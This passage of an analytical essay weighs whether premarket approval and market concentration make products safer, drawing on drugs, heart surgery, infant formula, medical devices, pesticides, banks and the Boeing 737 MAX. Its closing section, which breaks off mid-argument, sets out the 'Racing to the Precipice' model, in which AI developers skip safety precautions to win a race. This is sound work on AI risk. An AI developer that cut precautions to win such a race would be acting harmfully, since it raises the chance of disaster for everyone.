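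The evidence so far leans towards learning as the explanation. Still, a reviewer who has handled 20 applications from one company knows its record and may also have become friendly with its staff, and a count of applications cannot separate the effects of knowledge and friendship.

The drugs' safety record after approval is more informative. If reviewers go easy on companies they like, those companies' drugs should cause more safety problems than similar drugs from others. Carpenter and Ting's results make this test harder to interpret, because even an impartial regulator can make more mistakes with large companies when testing is short. But capture would not easily explain why experienced companies had fewer false approvals after long testing. The weak link between earlier approvals and black-box warnings is some evidence of capture, so the question is not settled.

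Whether established firms' advantage comes from capture or familiarity affects which reforms would make patients safer. If large companies have captured the regulator, their drugs get too little scrutiny, and reducing the industry's influence would help. If familiarity is the cause, making the regulator more independent would leave the advantage in place, because the regulator Carpenter describes is already independent. Ordering it to treat every company as unfamiliar would make it ignore useful evidence and delay some safe drugs. It would do better to learn about unknown companies earlier, for instance by meeting them while they design their trials. That takes reviewers' time, which the FDA now pays for partly with the industry's fees.

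## Are products safer when fewer firms make them?

Costly trials and a regulator that decides faster on applications from companies it knows can both reduce the number of firms in a market. Having fewer firms tends to raise prices, as the generic drug figures showed. The effect on safety is much less clear, because there are plausible arguments on both sides and few markets where only the number of firms changed.

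### Why fewer firms might be safer

A firm with few competitors usually earns more, so it has more to lose if something goes wrong. Economists developed this argument mainly for banks. VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability* cites a 1990 paper by Michael Keeley for the worry that stronger competition makes banks less stable.

The same reasoning applies to a drug factory. Suppose it earns $10 million a year, which makes it worth about $100 million to an owner who wants a 10% return. The owner could save $5 million by putting off maintenance, with a 10% chance that inspectors find out and close the factory for good. The expected loss is $10 million, so the owner pays for the maintenance. If new competitors cut the profit to $3 million a year, the factory is worth only $30 million and the expected loss falls to $3 million, which is less than the $5 million saved by putting off maintenance.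 This incentive does not depend on lawsuits, unlike the liability that Rogers studied in device makers.

Products can also be safer when fewer firms make them because each firm gets more practice. A surgical team that does 400 operations a year sees rare complications more often than a team that does 50, and a factory that makes one product constantly has more chances to find out what goes wrong. Fewer firms are also easier to supervise. An agency that can make 200 inspections a year could visit each of 50 factories four times, but could visit each of 400 factories only once every two years.

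### Why fewer firms might be more dangerous

A company has less reason to improve its product when its customers have nowhere else to go. But competition only pushes companies to improve if buyers can tell a good product from a bad one, and in several of the markets below they can't.

Fewer firms usually also means fewer factories. Suppose each factory has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and a country has enough stock and spare capacity to cover the loss of up to 20% of its supply:

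| | One factory | Ten equal factories |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of output lost | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one factory fails | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of a shortage | 5% | 1.2% |

Together, the ten factories fail eight times as often as the single factory, but a shortage happens only if three or more fail in the same year. The single factory would therefore have fewer recalls but more shortages. The calculation assumes that the factories fail independently.

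A regulator may also be unable to close a factory that patients depend on, and the owner knows it. In the earlier example, the owner of the $100 million factory paid for maintenance because inspectors would close a neglected plant. If inspectors feared a shortage and would close it only one time in four, the owner's expected loss would fall to $2.5 million, and skipping maintenance would again be more profitable. So a lack of competitors makes the factory more valuable, but it can also make the threat to close it less believable.

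### Heart surgery with limited entry

Certificate-of-need laws are probably the cleanest test of whether having fewer providers makes care safer. They require a hospital to convince a state board that an area needs a new service before opening one, but they don't require a trial of how safely the hospital would provide it. The laws can therefore reduce the number of providers without adding the kind of testing that makes drug approval hard to interpret. Some American states have kept these laws and others have repealed them.

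Most of the research concerns coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. *Mortality in medicare beneficiaries following coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Vaughan-Sarrazin, Hannan and colleagues, 2002) studied more than 900,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, between 1994 and 1999. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the odds of death were 22% higher in states without certificate-of-need laws. Hospitals in those states did an average of 104 bypass operations a year, compared with 191 in states that had the laws throughout the study. Hospital volumes fell in states that repealed their laws during the study.

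We would expect this if practice makes surgeons safer, but states with certificate-of-need laws may differ in other ways. New York, for example, had such a law and also published its heart surgeons' death rates, which could have improved care by itself.

Later studies didn't find the same benefit. *Contemporary impact of state certificate-of-need regulations for cardiac surgery*, by DiSesa, O'Brien and colleagues, used the surgeons' own national database, which records patients' conditions in more detail than insurance claims do. Hospitals in states with the laws again did significantly more bypass operations, but their patients died at a similar rate to those in other states. *Certificate of need regulations and use of coronary revascularization* (2006) followed 1,139,792 Medicare patients after a heart attack. Those in states with the laws were less likely to have a blocked artery opened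 or bypassed in the first days, but about as likely to die within 30 days.

Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009), the study with the strongest design, used difference-in-differences to compare states that dropped the laws between 1989 and 2002 with states that kept them. After repeal, more hospitals offered bypass surgery and each did fewer operations, while the total number in the state stayed about the same. Bypass mortality fell relative to the states that kept their laws, though the difference did not last. It should have risen if fewer, busier hospitals were safer. Mortality from angioplasty, in which doctors open the artery with a balloon, did not differ.

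Busy hospitals generally have lower death rates, yet volume fell without more deaths. One explanation is that the lower death rates are partly a result of good surgeons becoming busy, because doctors send patients to the surgeons they think are best. If so, a law that sends more patients to an average surgeon would do little to make those patients safer.

Certificate-of-need laws also restricted entry less than their purpose suggests. Of 276 new heart surgery programmes at general hospitals, 53% opened in states with these laws (Cardiovascular Business; *Health Affairs*). If a law lets many newcomers in, comparing states with and without it will understate the effect of a stricter limit, whether good or bad.

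Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, reviewed 90 articles on the laws' effects. On average, the laws were associated with lower mortality from heart surgery, but also with higher mortality among elderly people overall and higher health spending. The laws might help heart surgery patients but harm others, for instance if people with other conditions have to travel further or wait longer. Conover and Bailey estimate that the laws' costs somewhat exceed their benefits. For heart surgery itself, the best-designed comparison does not support the idea that having fewer providers is safer.

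### Cheap injectable drugs

Hospitals buy generic injectable drugs, such as older chemotherapy medicines and anaesthetics, largely on price. A pharmacist looking at two vials can't tell which came from the cleaner factory. In 2013 Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, and the economist Marta Wosinska argued that this gives manufacturers little reason to spend more on quality than they must. A company that replaces an ageing production line has higher costs, but its customers can't see the improvement.

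Injectables are especially vulnerable because they must be sterile. A fault that a tablet maker could fix in days may force an injectables maker to stop and clean a whole line. In a 2019 report on 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017, the FDA traced 62% of the shortages to manufacturing or quality problems. About the same share of the drugs were sterile injectables.

In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) tested the link between competition and quality more directly, using 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014. Companies that faced more competition had more recalls caused by manufacturing faults. According to the Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak taught, companies under price pressure may lower their manufacturing standards.

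The researchers also suspect that generic companies under pressure make too few discretionary recalls, where a manager has some choice about whether the fault is serious enough. If so, there are more faults than the recall figures show. The figures also miss faults that nobody finds. But the drugs with the most competitors also tend to be old and cheap, and their factories may be old too, so competition may not be the only cause of the faults.

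The argument so far favours fewer firms, but low prices also drive companies out of the market. RAPS's *Report highlights cracks in the market* describes a working paper by Berndt, Conti and Murphy, who found that the median generic drug had two makers in the decade to 2016, down from between two and three earlier, and that 40% had one. A drug can therefore go through years of fierce price competition, during which companies spend little on its factories, and end up depending on one or two of those factories.

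In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited a factory in Ahmedabad, India, owned by Intas, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, used in the United States. They found shredded quality records and others that an employee had doused with acid. Intas stopped production, and by the spring of 2023 American cancer centres were rationing the drug. They also ran short of carboplatin, a close substitute. The FDA then let a Chinese company, Qilu, import an unapproved version of cisplatin. Because the country depended so heavily on one factory, the FDA lost some control over the product as well as the supply.

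In other cases the regulator has let the troubled factory keep supplying drugs. ProPublica reported in 2025 that, since 2013, the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans it had placed on foreign factories, usually to avoid shortages. An exemption can be the right decision, since a cancer patient may well be better off with a drug from a poorly run factory than with none, but a manufacturer with no rivals can see that its drug is likely to be exempted.

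Generic injectables show that competition can damage quality when buyers choose on price and can't see quality, but they don't show that a monopoly would maintain its factories well. A sole maker could charge enough to pay for good maintenance, but buyers still couldn't tell whether it had done the work.

### Infant formula

Infant formula has had two serious failures in recent years, one at a very large company and one at a small new one. The FDA does not approve formula, but a company must notify it before selling a new one, and the FDA can object or ask questions. In 2021 the three largest firms had 88% of sales, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024). However those firms split that share, the HHI must have been at least 2,580.

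Abbott, the second-largest maker, had a plant in Sturgis, Michigan, that by most accounts produced about a fifth of American formula. In September 2021, a former employee told the FDA that the plant had falsified records, released untested formula and hidden information from FDA auditors in 2019. In February 2022, Abbott recalled several powdered formulas and stopped production. Soon after the plant reopened, a flood closed it again. Shelves were empty in much of the country that year, and panic buying made the shortage worse.

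The link between the plant and the illnesses that led to the recall is less certain than the shortage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified four infants who fell ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can be fatal to newborns, after eating formula from the plant. Two of them died. According to Citeline's *Before Infant Formula Recall, Abbott ‘Closed-Done’ With Investigation Complaint Referencing Death*, the FDA and Abbott both found *Cronobacter* in the production area, and Abbott had also found it in finished formula. Abbott said its testing showed no link to the illnesses, and the bacteria from the two patients whose samples could be compared did not match those in the plant. *Cronobacter* is common in homes, so the infants may have caught it elsewhere.

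If the former employee was right, though, a large, profitable company with a famous brand cut corners anyway. That would count against the argument that profits worth protecting make firms careful, or at least show that they don't always do so. About five months passed between the employee's report and the recall. The FDA's commissioner told Congress that a mailed copy of the complaint had gone astray before it reached senior officials, so the plant's importance to the national supply may not explain the delay.

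ByHeart, by contrast, began making formula only in March 2022 and had about 1% of the market. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) counts 48 infants in 17 states who fell ill with botulism, a form of poisoning that can paralyse the muscles used for breathing. All 48 went to hospital, and none died. It was the first documented outbreak of botulism in the United States that investigators had traced to formula. Of the 36 infants treated for botulism between August and early November 2025 who had been fed powdered formula, 15 had been fed ByHeart. If ByHeart had been no riskier than other brands, we would expect fewer than one, given its 1% market share.

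FDA inspectors had already found faults at ByHeart. The agency gave the company's plant in Reading, Pennsylvania, its worst rating after an inspection in January 2024, though the plant had stopped operating the previous September. Inspectors found lesser problems at ByHeart's Iowa plant in February 2025 and nothing that needed action at its Oregon plant a month later.

This evidence favours large established companies less than it seems to, because the contamination may have come from one. Bacteria in ByHeart's formula matched bacteria in organic whole milk powder that the FDA collected at Dairy Farmers of America, a large and long-established cooperative that had dried the milk for ByHeart's supplier, Organic West Milk. FDA inspectors visited the cooperative's drying plant in Nevada in late 2025 and found nothing objectionable, according to the agency's outbreak report (FDA, 2026). The cooperative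 said that its powder had passed the required tests and that companies selling to consumers are responsible for processing ingredients properly (HealthDay, *Two companies tied to milk powder in infant formula botulism outbreak*). The FDA has not established how the spores got into the powder.

A second outbreak followed in the spring of 2026. Four infants in three states fell ill after drinking formula from Nara Organics, another small brand, which had its formula made in Europe. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2026) traced the milk to the same supplier and the same drying company. The CDC's *When People Got Sick* (2026) concluded that the two outbreaks probably had a common source. During the first investigation, the FDA had asked Organic West Milk who else bought its milk for formula, but the list it received left out Nara's manufacturers. With a full list, the agency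 could have checked Nara's formula months before any of the four infants fell ill.

ByHeart and Nara look more like a single failure that reached two brands than two separate cases of a new company making dangerous formula. The ten factories in the earlier table were safe from a shortage only because they failed independently. If all ten bought their milk powder from one dryer, a single contaminated batch could close them all at once.

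The National Academies committee similarly concluded from the 2022 shortage that a reliable supply depends on how concentrated production is, not on how many companies sell formula. Perrigo, for example, makes both store brands and many independent brands. The committee suggested that regulators could learn from the rules for "too big to fail" banks and expect more of a plant that supplies a large part of the market.

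Approval rules are probably not the main reason the formula market is so concentrated. State programmes for low-income families buy more than half of all American formula, and each state gives its contract to a single company. The Federal Trade Commission warned, as FERN's *FTC* reports, that these contracts can shut out new suppliers and make a single contamination far more disruptive. The National Academies committee agreed that the contracts concentrate sales within each state. It did not agree that they explain national concentration, because the market was already this concentrated in 1987, before competitive bidding became the rule, and is similarly concentrated in other rich countries. However, manufacturers told the committee that some FDA requirements for showing a formula's nutritional quality kept competitors out.

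The biggest difference between the two cases is that the loss of one Abbott plant caused a national shortage, while the loss of ByHeart's entire output caused none. But ByHeart's formula was much more clearly linked to illness than Abbott's. Two cases are too few to show whether large manufacturers make safer formula in general, and nobody seems to have compared contamination rates by company size across the industry.

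### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report figures by type of manufacturer for medical devices that use AI in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024, they checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in total. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

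Publicly listed companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. They had about one recall for every three devices, compared with one for every 30 among other companies. The odds that a device was recalled at least once were 5.9 times as high for listed companies, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6.

These figures don't fit the idea that established companies make safer products, but they don't show the reverse either. The researchers adjusted for the device's medical specialty, when it was cleared, and whether the company reported testing it clinically, but not for how widely hospitals used it. If a large company's scanner is in 5,000 hospitals and a start-up's is in 50, a hundred times as many hospitals could notice a fault in the large company's product. A large company may also have staff to investigate complaints and file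 recalls, while a small one may miss the problem or quietly fix it in the next version. The study left out software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early, but they offer this as a question for further research. Some of the listed companies were also small, so listed companies can't simply be treated as large ones.

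The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, regardless of who made them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate study of 903 AI devices, also found that recalls were more likely when information about clinical studies was missing. Nearly all of these devices came through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a company to test its device on patients before selling it. These findings are some evidence that premarket tests make a product safer, but they don't show how many firms should make it.

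### Banks, where economists have looked hardest

Economists have tested the link between competition and safety far more often in banking than in medicine, if a bank's safety means its chance of staying solvent. They started with two conflicting theories. In Keeley's, competition reduces the future profits that make a bank careful. In the other, banks that face little competition charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects and leaves the banks with more bad loans.

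Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates of the link between the two from 31 studies. They controlled for 35 features of the studies' design and found moderate signs that researchers or journals had tended to leave out some kinds of result. After they corrected for this, the average link was close to zero.

An average near zero could mean that competition doesn't matter, or that it helps in some countries and harms in others. Banks also differ from drug makers, since many governments insure bank deposits and one bank's failure can bring down others. So we can't use the result to predict how the safety of heart implants would change if half their makers left the market. But it is a good reason to doubt any general claim that having fewer firms makes an industry safer or more dangerous.

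Havránek and Žigraiová also found that results depended systematically on how a study defined competition and stability. A study might measure competition by the largest banks' share of the market, or by how far a bank can raise its prices above its costs. These measures can give different results, because two large banks may compete hard with each other, while fifty small banks may not compete at all if each is the only one in its town.

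## Does approval favour safer new products or protect old ones?

Approval can also make people less safe by keeping an old product in use while a safer one waits for review. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, based a general criticism of American safety law on this point. He distinguished two ways of regulating a risk. Under "screening", which is essentially premarket approval, the regulator can refuse a product because the firm hasn't proved it safe. Under "standard setting", a firm carries on as before until the regulator can show that a hazard is serious and issues a rule against it.

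Congress mostly applied screening to new risks and standard setting to old ones. In 1983, American agencies screened new aircraft, nuclear plants, pesticides and food additives, but only set standards for cars and the burning of coal. The difference matters most when a product's risks are poorly understood, because screening keeps a new product off the market while standard setting lets an old one stay on. Standard-setting agencies also had to consider costs. Regulators could not set a limit on cotton dust in textile mills that threatened the industry's survival, so they chose one that they expected to leave 15% of the workers with a lung disease.

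Huber's explanation is political. Banning an old product angers the people who make and use it, while the people who would have gained from a product that never reaches the market don't know what they have lost.

One of Huber's examples is the soft-drink bottle. The FDA banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no legal power to consider whether they were safer than glass bottles, which sometimes exploded and injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber wanted regulators to make that comparison routinely, and to put products that can replace one another under a single agency. But another plastic, PET, soon replaced glass in most large soft-drink bottles, so the ban did not keep people using glass for long.

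His argument depends on the factual claim that new products are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". If that is wrong often enough, screening saves lives despite the delay.

### How long does a delay take to pay off?

Suppose a million people use an old product that injures 1,000 of them a year, and a replacement is ready. There is a 90% chance that the replacement is sound and would injure 400 people a year, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden defect and would injure 3,000.

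With a light test, everyone switches to the new product at once, and the expected number of injuries is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 660 a year. A stricter test takes three years and always finds the defect if there is one. During those three years, the old product injures 1,000 people a year. After that, people switch if the new product is sound and otherwise keep the old one, so the expected number is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 460 a year.

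| Total expected injuries | Light test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 1,980 | 3,000 |
| After 5 years | 3,300 | 3,920 |
| After 10 years | 6,600 | 6,220 |
| After 20 years | 13,200 | 10,820 |

The stricter test leaves people worse off for about eight years and better off after that. It never makes them better off if something better replaces both products within five years, or if Huber is right and replacements have no hidden defects. But if more than about 23% of replacements are defective, the light test is worse from the first year.

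The result also depends on how quickly people notice a defect. If doctors notice it after two years under the light test and the regulator withdraws the product, injuries drop to 460 a year from the third year, and the total under the stricter test stays 1,220 injuries higher for good. A strict test is therefore more valuable for harms that are hard to see in use, such as a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, than for obvious ones, such as a part that visibly breaks.

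### Pesticides after 1972

Pesticides can do this kind of slow harm. Until 1970, American rules in practice required a maker to show that its pesticide worked and to label its acute toxicity, the harm from short exposure. In 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to also assess chronic harm from long exposure and harm to fish and wildlife. A new pesticide may now need up to 70 kinds of test.

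Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo (1994), in *Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice*, followed the companies that developed pesticides for the American market. Health and environmental tests rose from 17.5% of the industry's research spending in 1972 to 45.5% in 1989. The industry changed as follows:

| | 1972 | 1979 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 33 | 36 | 19 |
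| Smaller companies | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| Larger companies | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Four largest companies' share of sales | 49.6% | 40.7% | 48.3% |
| Foreign companies' share of sales | 18% | 21% | 43% |

When the share of research money that went to these tests rose by three percentage points, the industry lost about one smaller company. The effect on larger companies was about half as big. But the number of companies had not fallen by 1979. It fell in the 1980s, when farmers' demand for pesticides was also weakening and the market had matured. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo adjusted for both, but they had only 18 yearly figures. Testing costs rose for most of that time, so their effect is hard to separate from the effects of other things that rose at the same time.

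The "smaller" companies weren't start-ups either, and included the pesticide businesses of Mobil, the oil company, and PPG, the paint and glass maker. They had plenty of money but too few pesticide sales to spread the cost of the tests over, the same disadvantage small drug companies face. Many sold their pesticide businesses to larger producers. Foreign companies gained because they could bring in chemicals they had developed for other countries. The four largest companies had about the same share of sales at the end as at the beginning, so the market lost firms without becoming much more concentrated.

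In *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1998), Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo estimated that a 10% increase in the cost of the required tests reduced the number of new pesticides by about 20%. Two other measures of regulation gave 15% and 16%. These figures look high. The EPA's rules had nearly doubled the cost of testing by 1982, which by the first estimate would have cut new pesticides by about three-quarters. The actual fall was 35%, though higher research spending may have made up some of the difference.

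They also recorded which new pesticides had known harmful effects, judged by what scientists knew in the early 1990s:

| | 1972–76 | 1985–89 |
|---|---|---|
| New pesticides | 46 | 30 |
| Chronic effects on human health | 6 (13%) | 1 (3%) |
| High acute toxicity | 7 (15%) | 7 (23%) |
| Harmful to fish or wildlife | 18 (39%) | 12 (40%) |
| At least one listed effect | 27 (59%) | 18 (60%) |

Only chronic effects became rarer, and that decline could be due to chance. If the seven pesticides with chronic effects had been spread at random over the two periods, the later one would have had one or none about 15% of the time. In 1980–84, 7 of 36 new pesticides had chronic effects, a higher share than in the early 1970s.

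The results of the statistical model are more favourable. After adjusting for farm prices, industry growth and research spending, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found that a 10% increase in testing costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, raised the number of new "less toxic" pesticides by 5%. They defined these as pesticides with no chronic effects and no harm to fish or wildlife. *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* (1995), a working paper on the same question, estimates that industry testing cost about $29 million for each new pesticide whose toxicity changed.

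Of the markets with premarket approval, this one is the closest example of a market that lost its small firms while its products became safer. The loss of firms is much better established than the gain in safety, which probably consists of fewer chemicals that slowly harm people.

There is good reason to expect such a gain. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo cite a study in which farmers responded roughly 20 times as strongly to a pesticide's effectiveness as to its safety for users or for water. Chemicals that kill pests well also tend to be more toxic to other organisms, so without a rule, a company earns most by looking for potent chemicals and paying little attention to their side effects. After the EPA banned DDT and several other pesticides that persist in the environment, companies turned their research to chemicals that break down quickly.

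Huber's concern has some support here too. New pesticide registrations for vegetables and other minor crops fell from 62 in 1972–76 to 15 in 1985–89, while those for major crops such as corn hardly changed. Vegetable growers therefore had fewer new products to replace their old ones. The 1972 law ordered the EPA to bring old pesticides up to the new standards, but the agency did not finish reviewing them until 2008.

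### Devices built on earlier devices

The FDA's 510(k) route is close to what Huber recommended, since it compares a new device with one already on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices that firms sold before the 1976 law without having to prove them safe.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for a short test to detect. After seven generations, the newest device would fail 41% more often than the original (1.05⁷ = 1.41), although each device had seemed as safe as its predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for the gradual change of technology through repeated clearances, and gives all-metal hip implants and surgical mesh as examples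 of products it has led to.

Surgical mesh is a netting that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back through 400 earlier devices, an average of seven generations. They found that 97% of the devices descended from six meshes on sale before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. They found no clinical evidence in the FDA's public records for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each.

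Three meshes in this family tree had been recalled for flaws in their design or materials. Each had been on sale for three to five years before the recall, long enough for other companies to use it as a predicate. Of the 74 recent meshes with a known ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of the recalled meshes. The newer meshes may not have the same flaws, because a company may copy one feature of a predicate and not another.

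Two larger studies found that devices based on recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one later (plausible range 3.6 to 11.4). *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% were later recalled. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for a device whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls when it was cleared.

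A company that copies a faulty design probably copies some of its faults, which would explain both results. But some kinds of device are riskier than others, so a device and its predicate can both be recalled without sharing a flaw, and matching may not fully correct for this. The problem is also limited, since only about 6% of devices in the larger study had a predicate with a recall under way.

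Old predicates don't seem dangerous in themselves. In the larger study, devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because a design's faults become known over years of use. In 2018 the FDA said it wanted companies to rely on predicates less than ten years old, but these figures suggest a predicate's safety record matters more than its age.

Recall rates can't show whether the PMA route would be safer. According to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, 32% of PMA devices were recalled within nine years, compared with 12.6% of 510(k) devices. But the two routes cover different kinds of device, which can include pacemakers for PMA and wheelchairs for 510(k). Surgical mesh gives a better comparison, because the FDA moved one use of it, vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse, from Class II to Class III. Companies still selling mesh for that use then had to submit PMA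 applications. In 2019, after thousands of women had had the operation, the FDA ordered those companies to stop selling it because they hadn't shown that it was safe and effective enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. It first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the 12th design derived from that aircraft, by amending the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one.

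The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explains in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) how the FAA treats changes to a certified design. The changed parts and the parts they affect must in principle meet current rules, though the FAA allows exceptions. Everything else can stay under the rules that applied before. Some of the rules for the MAX dated from 1967.

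The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered MCAS repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed designs. The rule worked well for individual changes but not for their combined effects or for how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The team recommended criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate.

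The 737 MAX only partly fits Huber's argument. The earlier generation of the 737 had a good safety record, so the amended certificate did not keep a dangerous old aircraft in service. The fatal fault was in a new part, which the FAA did have to review. But the amended certificate let the manufacturer change an old design a piece at a time, without anyone having to examine the whole aircraft as if it were new. A long chain of 510(k) devices has the same weakness.

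Approval was also only one of Boeing's reasons for keeping the 737. Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and a new Boeing design would have arrived years later and cost billions of dollars more. Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted an aircraft their pilots could fly after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA sets the training requirements, so part of this pressure came from regulation, but airlines would have to pay to retrain pilots for an unfamiliar cockpit under any rules.

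The FAA also delegates much of its work to the manufacturer, so Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the agency's behalf. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the review team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees acting for the FAA.

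Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blaming regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. The facts fit capture, but they also fit an agency that had too few engineers and depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. The review team suggested making delegation less bureaucratic so that engineers on both sides could talk more easily, and didn't recommend ending it. Delegation does favour incumbents, though, because a company must have experience of the FAA's procedures before the agency will trust it with the work.

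Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, so their market is a test of whether having a few closely supervised firms makes products safer. It has been very safe overall, with one American airline passenger killed in an accident in the ten years before the 2019 review. But Boeing had an enormous amount to lose and still took risks with the 737 MAX. It faced commercial pressure even with only one major rival, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the main causes identified in the House report.

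The FAA was also slow to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, yet the FAA let it keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when hundreds of people had died and most other countries had already grounded it. The FAA then kept it grounded for 20 months, even though Boeing was one of only two suppliers.

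### When is approval the cause?

An old product can stay in use because a new one costs too much to develop, because customers know how to use it, or because nobody has a better idea. To show that approval is responsible, we would need to see replacements slow down where the cost of approval is the greatest burden, but not elsewhere. The evidence on minor crops comes close to this. A farm recession or a shortage of new chemistry should have hurt research for corn as well as for vegetables, but registrations held steady for corn, where sales could pay for the tests. After devices were down-classified, their patents rose relative to those for similar devices, which is stronger evidence. Judging by the comparison with Britain, American law explains only part of the decline in new drugs after 1962. There is no such comparison for the 737 MAX, and Boeing would probably have chosen to update the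 737 even if certifying a new aircraft had been much cheaper.

Strict review can also push research towards safer products. ITIF (2011), a review by an American think tank, describes the Porter hypothesis, the theory that safety and environmental rules regularly lead companies to innovate. This seems likely under conditions like those in the pesticide market. Buyers weren't paying for safety, so a company gained little by offering it voluntarily. The EPA tested for the particular harms it wanted to prevent. A pesticide took 7 to 11 years to develop, so companies had a strong reason to find out early what the agency would require and drop chemicals that were likely to fail. The EPA could also ban an old pesticide, which opened its market to a safer one.

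The 510(k) route gives companies less incentive to make devices safer. A device only has to match its predicate, so the FDA gives a company no credit for making it safer. If a safety improvement uses different technology, the company may have to submit more data than it would for a copy.

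## Would fewer AI developers make AI safer?

Some researchers fear that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI system could gain a lead that nobody else can close, whereas a company that launches the second drug for a disease can still make money from it. Each AI developer would then have a reason to skip any precaution that slows it down, and that reason would be stronger with more rivals. If this is right, having fewer developers would make AI safer, even if they charged more and improved their products more slowly. Evidence from drugs, devices and infant formula can't be used to test this argument, because companies in those markets don't expect being first to give them a permanent lead.

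### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this argument a simple mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the danger depends on four things besides the number of teams:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
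- Safety is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Hostility, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- Information is what teams know about capability. They may know nobody's, only their own, or everybody's.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

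The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the least skilled team can tie with the most skilled by skipping every precaution while the other skips none. If µ is 10, doing so makes up for only a tenth of the gap in skill.

Suppose µ and e are both 1, two teams are racing, nobody knows any team's capability, and both teams have chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, because half of wins end in success, so it gains 0.005. But it was already going to win half the time, and each of those wins is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

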